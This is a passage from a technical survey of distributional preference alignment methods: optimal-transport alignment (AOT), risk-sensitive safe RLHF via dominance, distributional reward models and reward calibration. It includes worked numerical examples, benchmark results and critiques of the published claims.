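With paired data, each pair has a margin $\log\big(\pi(y_w\mid x)/\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$, the log-odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one. The paired definition requires the margins under the trained policy to dominate the margins under the reference policy. For a single pair, this is DPO's condition with the terms rearranged. The unpaired variant also runs on paired data if one ignores the pairing.

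### A penalty on quantile gaps

Dominance either holds or fails, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Melnyk and colleagues therefore minimise a softer quantity:

$$\int_0^1 h\big(Q_U(t) - Q_V(t)\big)\,dt$$

Here $U$ is the distribution that should dominate, $V$ is the other one, and $h$ is a penalty on the gap between their quantiles. If $h$ is 1 for a negative gap and 0 otherwise, the integral is the share of quantile levels at which dominance fails. Small changes in the scores rarely change this share, so its gradient is useless for training. The hinge penalty $\max(0,-x)$ also accounts for the size of each violation, and with it the integral equals the Wasserstein distance from $U$ to the nearest distribution that dominates $V$. Squaring the hinge makes the gradient fade as a violation shrinks, so training may leave many small violations.

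In practice they use smooth penalties that still have a gradient at zero: the logistic penalty $\log(1+e^{-\beta x})$, the squared hinge with a margin $\max(0,\beta-x)^2$, and least squares $(\beta-x)^2$. The logistic penalty keeps falling after dominance holds, so minimizing it keeps widening the gaps.

For any convex $h$, the integral equals the minimum total cost in an optimal transport problem where the cost of matching a score $u$ with a score $v$ is $h(u-v)$. Because the scores are real numbers, sorting them solves the problem. Training usually minimises a transport cost to bring two distributions together. Here, the penalties are high when chosen answers score below rejected ones, so minimising the cost pushes the chosen scores above the rejected ones.

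### Sorting a batch

Each training step of unpaired AOT takes a batch of chosen and rejected answers, computes their scores, sorts the two lists separately, and matches them in order. The loss is the average penalty over the matched gaps. Consider a batch of four pairs:

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | | Rank | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | | lowest | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
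| 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 | | second | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1.4 | −1.6 | | third | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | −1.0 | 2.1 | | highest | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The policy ranks the third pair in the wrong order. After sorting, every gap is positive, so dominance holds. The average gap is 0.625 on both sides of the table because sorting only rearranges the scores. With the logistic penalty and $\beta=1$, the average loss is 0.63 for the original pairs (DPO's loss) and 0.44 for the sorted pairs (AOT's loss). AOT's loss can never exceed DPO's, because optimal transport minimizes the average loss over all transport plans, including the original pairing.

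Sorting also changes which answers the gradient acts on most strongly. The gradient's strength on a matched pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\times\text{gap})$. Under DPO, this weight is 0.83 for the misordered pair, more than for the other three pairs combined. Under AOT, the same two answers are in separate matches, with weights of only 0.31 and 0.35. The largest weight, 0.45, is on the match between 1.1 and 0.9. These are answers to different prompts, and the policy already ranks both of their original pairs correctly.

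The two losses start out the same. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference policy, so every score is zero and the first gradient is the same for any matching. The losses begin to differ only as the scores spread out, and they are always identical when a batch contains just one pair.

The simplest version of AOT sorts the scores and then computes the gradient as if the matching were fixed. Melnyk and colleagues prove that the bias in this gradient vanishes as the batch grows, provided that the scores are bounded and continuously distributed, among other conditions. They also propose soft sorting, which uses an entropy term and the Sinkhorn algorithm to smooth the strict order so that the gradient can reflect changes in it. The choice between soft and hard sorting made little difference in their tests. On a benchmark described below, soft sorting scored 44.3 and hard sorting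 43.8 with the paired variant, while soft sorting scored 48.4 and hard sorting 49.2 with the unpaired one.

### What the weaker condition permits

If every chosen answer scores at least as high as its rejected partner, then at least as many chosen as rejected answers score above any threshold, so dominance holds. The converse is false, as the example shows, and dominance can hold even when most pairs are in the wrong order. Suppose the chosen scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and their partners score 1.9, 2.9, 3.9 and 0.9. Three of the four pairs are in the wrong order, but after sorting, each chosen score is 0.1 higher than the rejected score at the same rank, so dominance holds.

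The paired variant has the same weakness. Suppose the reference policy has a margin of 3 on one prompt and −1 on another, and training swaps the two. The distribution of margins is unchanged, so the condition still holds, but the policy now favours the rejected answer on the first prompt, which it used to get right.

On paired data, then, AOT imposes a weaker constraint than DPO. If it still trains better models, the reason must be how strongly the loss pushes on each example, which could, for instance, make it more tolerant of wrong labels. AOT pushes less on the third label in the table, which helps if that label is an annotator's mistake but lets a real model error remain if the label is right.

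AOT cannot distinguish these cases, because its distributions describe scores across examples, not how people differ over one example. A simple calculation suggests that the unpaired variant can even erase disagreement that DPO would preserve. If one prompt has two answers, A and B, and many labels that split 60–40 in favour of A, the chosen list is 60% A and 40% B, and the rejected list is 40% A and 60% B. Sorting matches A with A and B with B wherever it can, so a fifth of the matches pair a chosen A with a rejected B, and none pair a chosen B with a rejected A. The logistic loss therefore keeps falling as A's lead in score grows, and no finite lead minimises it, whereas DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the predicted preference for A is 60%.

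This effect is weaker in small batches, because chance sometimes gives B the majority. In batches of 35 such labels, the loss is lowest at a predicted preference of about 96%. The calculation is only a guide because real batches mix many prompts, but opposing labels clearly cancel, as they would if the minority labels were mistakes. The paired variant avoids the problem in this example if the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, because all the reference margins are then zero, so sorting has no effect and the loss equals DPO's.

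### Scores from different prompts

DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the reward cancels. In unpaired AOT, the matched answers usually belong to different prompts, which have different values of $Z(x)$. AOT leaves the term out, so its scores measure how good an answer is compared with the other answers the reference policy might give to the same prompt, and are not rewards on a common scale.

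This can conflict with labels based on absolute quality. Suppose an easy prompt has two equally likely answers with rewards of 5 and 6, and a hard prompt has two with rewards of 0 and 1. A labeller who marks everything above 3 as good will mark both easy answers as chosen and both hard answers as rejected. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy from the exact solution gives each pair of answers the same scores, −0.62 and 0.38. Every sorted gap is therefore zero, but AOT's logistic loss would go on changing the policy even though it is already optimal for these rewards.

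Pooling also mixes examples that differ in ways unrelated to quality. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the margins in the paired variant depend heavily on the lengths of the two answers. A quantile of the pooled distribution may reflect these differences as much as it reflects preference.

### The rate of convergence

Melnyk and colleagues prove that if a policy minimises the AOT loss on $n$ examples, its expected transport cost on the underlying distribution exceeds the lowest achievable cost by at most a constant times $n^{-1/2}$. This is the same rate at which a sample average converges to the true mean.

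The theorem assumes that the penalty $h$ is convex and bounded, with a limited slope. The scores must change smoothly with the model's parameters and lie in a fixed interval, which developers can arrange by clipping them. The parameters must also stay within a bounded region. If some policy in the class achieves dominance and $h$ is the squared hinge without a margin, the violation itself shrinks to zero at this rate.

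For language models, the theorem mainly supports the form of the objective. In the proof, the constant grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters, so the bound is uninformative when parameters far outnumber examples, as they do in fine-tuning. The theorem also concerns the exact minimiser over the whole dataset, whereas training sorts one small batch at a time. A batch of 35 examples contains very little information about the most extreme 1% of scores.

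### The 2024 experiments

In their main experiments, from May 2024, Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, an instruction-tuned variant of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. They trained it on UltraFeedback Binarized, a set of over 60,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They compared AOT with DPO, Identity Policy Optimization (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). IPO is a pairwise method that uses a squared loss instead of DPO's logistic loss. KTO also accepts unpaired data, and compares each answer with the average score of the opposite group.

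The main benchmark was AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 was the main judge, and further tests used the cheaper Llama-3-70B. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation over four separate rounds of training and evaluation.

| Method | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, Llama-3-70B as judge | Llama-3-70B, four runs |
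|---|---|---|---|
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 48.4 | 48.1 ± 0.35 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 44.3 | 46.8 ± 1.48 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 43.1 | 45.7 ± 1.56 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 36.8 | 39.2 ± 2.35 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 35.7 | 33.8 ± 1.23 |
| Merlinite-7B before training | 17.1 | 28.8 | 28.8 |

The comparison between unpaired AOT and DPO is the most informative. The published AOT algorithm uses the same logistic penalty as DPO, and $\beta$ was 0.01 for every method, so the two should differ only in the matching. Unpaired AOT scored about nine points higher in the last column, which suggests that sorting helped. However, IPO kept the pairs and gained most of that advantage by changing the shape of the loss. Its score is within one standard deviation of paired AOT's. A developer who wants a higher AlpacaEval score may therefore not need a distributional objective.

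AOT also came first on AlpacaEval with four other starting models, though the size of its lead varied. With OpenHermes-2.5, the better AOT variant scored 24.4 and the best alternative scored 17.9. With Llama-3-8B, the scores were 35.8 and 33.2.

On six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, the methods mostly scored close to one another. With Merlinite, for example, unpaired AOT scored 62.8 on the knowledge test MMLU and DPO scored 63.1. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, KTO did best with 53.9, ahead of paired AOT (53.1) and unpaired AOT (51.8). IPO trailed on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, scoring 46.5 against 51.1 for unpaired AOT.

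Longer answers do not seem to explain AOT's result. An AOT-trained Merlinite scored 29.9% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard before correction for length and 31.7% after. In the conference version, Melnyk and colleagues call it the best 7B model on the benchmark at the time. That claim appears too strong, because the leaderboard they reproduce in the preprint also includes Storm-7B, with a length-corrected score of 48.9%.

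There is less evidence for truly unpaired data, where AOT has its clearest advantage in principle because DPO and IPO cannot use such data. Melnyk and colleagues trained on two datasets with one rated answer per prompt, HelpSteer and BeaverTails, and split the ratings at the median. AOT and KTO differed by less than a point on nearly every test. The exception was TruthfulQA after training on BeaverTails, where AOT scored 56.3 and KTO 43.5. They did not report AlpacaEval scores for these runs.

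AOT performed better with the logistic penalty than with either squared one, and larger batches gave higher AlpacaEval scores, up to the hardware limit of 35 examples per processor. Melnyk and colleagues connect the batch-size result to their convergence theorem. The result also fits the idea that sorting itself helps, since AOT with a batch of one pair is the same as DPO. But larger batches can improve training for other reasons, and the experiment varied batch size only for AOT.

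None of these tests measured whether a policy reflects a divided population. AlpacaEval records how often one judge prefers an answer, so a policy can collapse onto the majority's view without losing points.

### Use in training libraries

AOT adds only a few lines to a DPO program, and Melnyk and colleagues released it through TRL, an open-source training library. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the ordinary logistic DPO loss as the default and a single setting for choosing other losses. In *DPO trainer*, a copy of the documentation, the options include "aot" and "aot_unpaired". EasyDeL, another library, offers "aot" and "aot_pair". So "aot" presumably means the paired variant in TRL and the unpaired variant in EasyDeL, which is worth checking before comparing results.

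### Dominance over a policy's own answers

AOT scores a fixed set of answers that other models or people may have written. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) later applied dominance to answers the policy itself generates. It builds on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The harm score is called a cost. Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit, but the average can stay below that limit even when a few answers are very harmful.

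Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the distribution of costs under the trained policy with the distribution under the reference policy. Both distributions cover answers to many prompts. At each quantile level RAD measures how far the cost has fallen, and it requires the total improvement to reach a threshold $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\ Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(t) - Q_\theta(t)\big)\,dt \ \ge\ \kappa$$

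During training, the method samples answers from the policy, estimates the quantiles of their costs, and uses the Sinkhorn algorithm to obtain a gradient. It then adjusts the policy with reinforcement learning.

Despite the method's name, this constraint doesn't guarantee dominance. It averages the improvements across quantiles and counts any quantile that has become worse as zero. Suppose the reference policy's costs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the trained policy's are −23, −11, −9 and 13. The improvements are 20, 10, 10 and 0, which average 10, so the policy satisfies the constraint for $\kappa=10$ even though its worst answer has become much more harmful. AOT with a hinge penalty would instead count only the last quantile, where dominance fails. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not certify dominance by itself, but say that violations typically approach zero as training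 converges.

If there are no violations, the integral is the fall in average cost, and the constraint is the same as Safe RLHF's. RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others. One choice of weights corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Others increase the weight gradually towards the highest-cost quantiles.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails with three random seeds, setting Safe RLHF and RAD to aim for about the same reduction in average cost. According to the cost model, 55% of the starting model's answers were safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF. RAD reached 92% with equal weights, 88% with the weight concentrated on a single quantile, 94% to 96% with gradually rising weights, and 97% with CVaR weights. The paper's claim that RAD is consistently safer than the baselines is therefore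 true only of the versions that emphasise the costly tail.

A test on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests for harmful content, gave similar results. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training. With equal weights, the model won 38.0% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 39.8%. With exponentially rising weights, it won 28.0%, lost 19.9% and tied the rest, and it was about as helpful as Safe RLHF according to the reward model. The CVaR version also won more often than it lost, but it was less helpful and had a higher average cost. These results support paying attention to the tail of the cost distribution, but they give little reason to prefer plain dominance to an average.

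### Risk measures inside a pairwise loss

Preference training can also use a risk measure without pooling scores. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds one to DPO at the level of single tokens. The method builds on an earlier token-level version of DPO, which includes a KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the reference policy and the trained policy. It replaces the average of log-ratios in this divergence with a risk measure such as CVaR, which depends on the tail of the log-ratios, and sums the results over the tokens of each answer.

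The method, Ra-DPO, still learns from one preference pair at a time. "Risk" here means drifting far from the reference policy, whereas in RAD it means giving harmful answers. In experiments with GPT-2 Large and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, Ra-DPO generally drifted less than the earlier token-level method and ranked preference pairs with similar or better accuracy.

Its AlpacaEval results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 of 55.7% for one version of Ra-DPO and 44.7% for DPO, in an evaluation based on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia assistant. Such small Pythia models are unlikely to have given better answers than GPT-4 more than half the time, so the scores are weak evidence of answer quality.

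## Reward models that predict how people's judgments are spread

A reward model that outputs a distribution of judgments instead of a single number can predict how people disagree about one answer, which Alignment via Optimal Transport does not do. One early design learns this distribution from many ratings of the same answer, and another learns it from ordinary preference pairs.

### Six categories and a transport loss

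*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM). Each rater puts an answer into one of six categories, each with a fixed score.

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| 2. Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| 3. Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| 4. Helpful, harmful | −1 |
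| 5. Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| 6. Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

The shares of raters in the six categories form the target distribution for that answer. The model reads a prompt and an answer and predicts the six shares. Its loss is the optimal transport cost between the predicted shares and the target, where moving probability between two categories costs the absolute difference between their scores.

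Li and colleagues use the target (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0) as an example. Suppose one model predicts 0.9 for the first category but misplaces the other 0.1 in the third, while another misplaces it in the sixth. The cheapest plan moves this 0.1 back to the second category, so the losses are

$$0.1\times|0.5-(-1)| = 0.15 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times|0.5-(-3)| = 0.35$$

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to the categories raters chose, so it cannot distinguish these two predictions. (Strictly, it is infinite for both, because each gives zero probability to the second category.)

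In this example, though, the transport loss equals the error in the average score. The target averages 0.95, and the two predictions average 0.8 and 0.6. The loss adds information when errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. If half the raters choose the first category and half the sixth, the average is −1. A model that predicts everyone will choose the third category gets this average right, but its transport loss is 2.

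### A value judgment in the cost matrix

"Not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both score −1, so moving probability between them doesn't change the loss. Suppose every rater finds instructions for breaking into a house helpful but harmful. A model that predicts every rater will find them unhelpful but harmless has a loss of zero. Cross-entropy would penalise this mistake heavily.

The tie depends on the penalty for harm. The six scores equal a helpfulness score of 1, 0.5 or −1, minus 2 if the answer is harmful. Li and colleagues also list a separate score of −3 for harm. Subtracting 3 instead of 2 would give "helpful, harmful" a score of −2, and confusing it with "not helpful, harmless" would then add 1 to the transport loss per unit of probability. The ratings cannot determine which penalty is right. Whoever writes the table decides how much helpfulness makes up for harm, and that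 decision determines which judgments count as similar in the transport loss.

### Only the average reaches the policy

Before reinforcement learning, DPRM turns the predicted shares $p_k$ and the category scores $s_k$ into a single reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{6} p_k s_k$$

The policy then maximises this reward with the usual KL penalty. An answer that half the raters put in the first category and half in the sixth gets a reward of −1, as does one that everyone calls useless but harmless. The reward model predicts a different spread of ratings for each answer, but the policy is trained only on the single number.

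Li and colleagues prove that a higher reward always means a smaller transport distance to an ideal distribution, in which everyone chooses the first category. All the probability must move to that category, so the distance is $\sum_k p_k(1-s_k) = 1-r$, the best score minus the mean. The distance therefore contains no information beyond the mean. The spread would matter if the transport cost were the squared difference in scores, because the total cost would then be 8 for the divided answer and 4 for the unanimous one.

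Averaging category scores captures strength of feeling, which pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose 60% of raters put answer A in the first category and answer B in the second, while the other 40% put A in the sixth and B in the first. A wins the comparison 60–40, but its average score is −0.6 and B's is 0.7. Li and colleagues claim that DPRM gives a higher reward to whichever answer more people favour, but this example shows that the claim holds only if "favour" refers to the average score, not the number of people who prefer the answer.

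### Experiments with simulated raters

Li and colleagues had no large dataset of repeated human ratings, so they simulated one from 12,000 answer pairs in HH-RLHF. They asked a commercial language model to estimate how a wide range of people would divide across the six categories. They then had it rate the answers as characters such as a strict scientist, an impulsive teenager and an eccentric artist, and averaged these ratings into the estimate. This produced 24,000 distributions, one for each answer. For each rejected answer, they prompted the model to expect a worse result than for the chosen one, so the simulated ratings were unlikely to contradict the original annotator's preference.

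Li and colleagues then used a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model based on OPT to train policies based on OPT-2.7B, OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B. They compared three DPRM losses, which they call cross-entropy, Wasserstein and OT (optimal transport). For the Llama-2 policies, they also used prompts from a different dataset. Judges picked the best of five answers, so each policy would win 20% of the time by chance.

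| Policy | Wins with seven simulated judges (%) | Wins with human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.7 to 16.4 | 13.6 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 17.8 to 25.5 | 17.0 |
| DPRM, cross-entropy | 10.8 to 20.4 | 17.8 |
| DPRM, "Wasserstein" | 15.2 to 22.1 | 21.9 |
| DPRM, "OT" | 24.6 to 31.3 | 29.7 |

With human judges, the cross-entropy version barely beat the standard reward model, so predicting a distribution helped little by itself. The advantage seems to come from the transport loss, but the paper does not explain how its two transport versions differ. An appendix gives the general definitions but not the cost function or the power used for the "Wasserstein" version. The "OT" version uses the absolute difference in scores as its cost function, which gives the distance $W_1$. If the "Wasserstein" version used the same cost function, the two were the same method,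 and the eight-point gap between them must have another cause.

Another test used DPRM to predict how people would judge the policies' answers. For OPT-2.7B, the predicted share of "helpful, harmless" verdicts was 23.5% before reinforcement learning, 24.2% with the standard reward model and 30.0% with the OT version. Since the OT policy was trained to maximise DPRM's reward, its higher share mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. The simulated judges also resembled the characters who had supplied the training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulated preferences are biased and propose collecting real ones.

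### Estimating spread from ordinary pairs

Distributional Preference Learning (DPL), the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for hidden context, needs no repeated ratings. It assumes that an answer's utility varies with the hidden context and predicts the distribution of that utility. In the mean-and-variance version, the distribution for answer $a$ is normal with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$. If the utilities of two answers are independent, then

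$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The training loss is the usual one, with this probability in place of the Bradley-Terry one. Unlike DPRM, DPL never compares its predicted distribution with an observed one.

The spread of people's judgments can't be determined from how they split on a single pair of answers. A lead of 0.36 in mean score with standard deviations of 1 gives the same 60–40 split as a lead of 1.07 with standard deviations of 3. The spread has to be inferred from how an answer does against different rivals. Suppose A beats a good answer 60% of the time, and the good answer beats a bad one 76% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A will beat the bad answer 83% of the time. If A actually wins only 65%, a large spread for A can explain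 why the quality of its rival matters so little.

The categorical version gives probabilities $p_i$ to ten evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 1. The chance of preferring $a$ is the chance that a draw from its distribution is higher than a draw from $b$'s, with ties counted as half:

$$P(a\succ b)=\sum_{i>j}p_i(a)\,p_j(b)+\tfrac12\sum_i p_i(a)\,p_i(b)$$

This distribution can have two peaks. However, the loss depends only on the order of the ten utilities, so stretching the gaps between them would change the means and variances without changing any prediction. Quantiles are safer for ranking answers, because stretching the gaps does not change which of two answers has the higher quantile.

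### A test for hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues measure hidden context across a dataset with

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

This is the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from variation within each answer, so a low value suggests that something outside the data affects people's judgments.

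They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the original data, a reward model can predict the criterion from the prompt, because most harmlessness prompts are attempts to elicit bad behaviour. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The corresponding values for the categorical model were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

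Both models detected the mixture, but a value of 0.53 indicates mixed data for one model and unmixed data for the other. The test can therefore compare datasets under the same model but has no general threshold. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the conflict, so detecting it was easier than finding an unknown one. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a co-author called detection the main use of the method and said high variance should prompt developers to look more carefully at their data.

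### Ranking answers by a low quantile

A predicted distribution can affect the policy if the reward depends on more than the distribution's mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues score each answer by the 0.01-quantile of its predicted utility, the value that the utility has a 99% predicted chance of exceeding. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. When a user tricks a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, known as a jailbreak, the answer may still be helpful. Its average utility can therefore be high, but annotators who judge harm will rate it low, which lowers the quantile.

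The test of this idea used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one jailbroken answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the jailbroken answer higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, on ordinary prompts, the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people chose.

| Reward model, trained on the mixed data | Jailbreak rate (%) | Helpfulness accuracy (%) |
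|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, mean | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, 0.01-quantile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical DPL, mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical DPL, 0.01-quantile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Both DPL models did worse than the standard model when responses were scored by the mean, so the improvement comes entirely from using the low quantile. The mean-and-variance model's gain over the standard model amounts to nine pairs. A standard model trained only on harmlessness had a jailbreak rate of 3.7%, but its helpfulness accuracy was no better than chance. No policy was trained in these experiments, so they don't show how well the quantile would work when a policy is optimised against it.

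Suppose two answers have the same mean and the same reference probability, but standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Their 0.01-quantiles differ by 1.16. With $\beta=0.1$, the exact optimal policy would give the less divisive answer more than 100,000 times as often as the other. The spread would now affect the policy by making it avoid answers that people disagree about. This is useful when the disagreement is a sign of harm. On a question where people have different but reasonable views, the policy would favour a bland answer instead of giving each view its share.

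Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply risk aversion when a model chooses among candidate answers, which avoids retraining. They use an entropic objective, whose standard form is

$$-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda r}\big]$$

where the average is over ratings $r$ of one answer and a larger $\lambda$ gives low ratings more weight. With $\lambda=1$, an answer that half of people rate 1 and half rate −3 scores about −2.3, while one that everyone rates −1 scores −1. Developers can limit the gap between an answer's mean and its entropic score. Zou and colleagues report less disagreement and less tail risk on alignment benchmarks, with competitive average quality.

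### Evidence from real annotators

Whether to penalize spread depends on why people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that keep individual judgments. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5. People disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting ties or slight preferences. In samples the researchers examined by hand, answer length contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors contributed to 14% and 24%. A risk-averse policy trained on such data might therefore learn to avoid controversial lengths and formats more than dangerous content.

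Zhang and colleagues also revised the mean-and-variance model. The original treats an annotator's utilities for two answers as independent, although people tend to judge similar answers alike. The revision allows these utilities to be correlated and also uses the strength of each preference. It counts a utility gap below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and a larger one as a strong preference. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the predicted shares of these labels and the annotators' shares. Another model, closer to DPRM, predicts the shares of the five HelpSteer2 ratings and is also trained with a KL loss.

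In the table, accuracy is agreement with individual annotators. Detection is the chance that a model ranks a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than a pair people agree on, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
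| Original mean-and-variance DPL | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Revised mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-rating model | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The original DPL loss detected some disagreement but was much worse than Bradley-Terry at predicting preferences. The revised model matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy, which suggests that the extra detail in the labels matters. Even the best detection score is modest, so a system that penalised predicted disagreement would often penalise answers that people agree on.

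*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) gives some support for using a transport loss on real ratings. Models trained to predict rating distributions with the earth mover's distance, another name for $W_1$, often tracked human variance better than models trained to predict the variance directly. But models underestimated the strongest disagreements and rarely predicted complete agreement.

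### Fixing the scale of the spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that preference pairs alone cannot determine the scale of a mean-and-variance model. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Neither change affects which of two answers has the higher 0.01-quantile. But the scale, like the zero point of ordinary rewards, could differ between prompts, making it hard to compare predicted variances across a dataset.

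Their remedy is to ask whether each answer's utility exceeds two fixed thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$. If shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of judgments exceed them, then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

If each answer's distribution is normal, the shares above the two thresholds determine its mean and standard deviation. For example, with 80% above 0 and 40% above 1, the mean is 0.77 and the standard deviation is 0.91.

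Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets with split votes and added these threshold labels, which they call anchors. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 71.7% for Bradley-Terry, 73.2% for the ordinary mean-and-variance model and 80.4% with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The same anchored model scored lower than Bradley-Terry on the human-preference benchmark PPE-P, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%.

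The anchors were scores from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. They may have improved accuracy by adding information from those models about answer quality, whether or not they helped to identify the variance. Each answer also had only one automated score, so the anchors don't show how much people's opinions of it vary.

When answers were selected using lower quantiles, they scored better on a separate reward model. The anchored models remained stable during reinforcement learning, while the scores of policies trained with the ordinary mean-and-variance model soon fell. These results support risk aversion more as a protection against reward errors than as a way to represent people who disagree.

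### Distributions with several peaks

A normal distribution has one peak, so it fits poorly when some people love an answer and others hate it. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 24% of the answers in a HelpSteer2 dataset with individual ratings had both low and high helpfulness ratings. Their model generates a reward by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the prompt and answer. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of rewards whose distribution can have any shape.

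They compared these samples with the human ratings, which run from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.80, against 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the model's distance was 0.85 and the baseline's was 1.02, but the baseline had a better Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.224 against 0.251. With only a few ratings per answer, even a perfect model would not reach zero on either measure. The model predicted several peaks for 63% of answers with polarised helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point.

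Wang and colleagues then ranked candidate answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, which improved accuracy over the mean alone by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. The predicted distributions were more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. On the reward-model benchmark RMB, accuracy was 4.6 to 7.3 points higher without the 30% of decisions in which the answers' predicted reward distributions overlapped most.

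## Calibrating reward scores and margins

The scale of a reward model's scores doesn't matter if developers only use the scores to rank answers to the same prompt. It matters if they use a score to decide how many answers to sample, or combine scores from different prompts in one objective. In those cases the scores need to be calibrated, which can mean several things.

A predicted probability is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency. For example, about 70% of the partial solutions that a model gives a 70% chance of success should succeed. For a predicted quantile, calibration means coverage, so 90% of outcomes should fall below the predicted 0.9-quantile. Quantile regression is meant to achieve coverage, and the process reward models described below are meant to achieve both kinds of calibration. In work on rank-based rewards, calibration means that scores are comparable across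 prompts, so an answer that scores 0.8 always beats 80% of the reference policy's answers. All three meanings differ from matching the share of annotators who prefer an answer.

### The pinball loss

Quantile regression trains a model to predict a chosen quantile by minimising the pinball loss. If the model predicts $q$ for the quantile at level $\tau$ and the outcome is $y$, the loss is

$$L_\tau(y,q) = \tau\max(0,\,y-q) + (1-\tau)\max(0,\,q-y)$$

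For the 0.9-quantile, predicting one unit too low gives a loss of 0.9, and predicting one unit too high gives a loss of 0.1. If nine out of ten outcomes lie below the prediction, raising it slightly adds 0.1 per unit to the loss for each of those nine and subtracts 0.9 per unit for the tenth. These changes cancel, so the loss is at its minimum. In general, the loss for the $\tau$-quantile is smallest when a share $\tau$ of the outcomes lies below the prediction.

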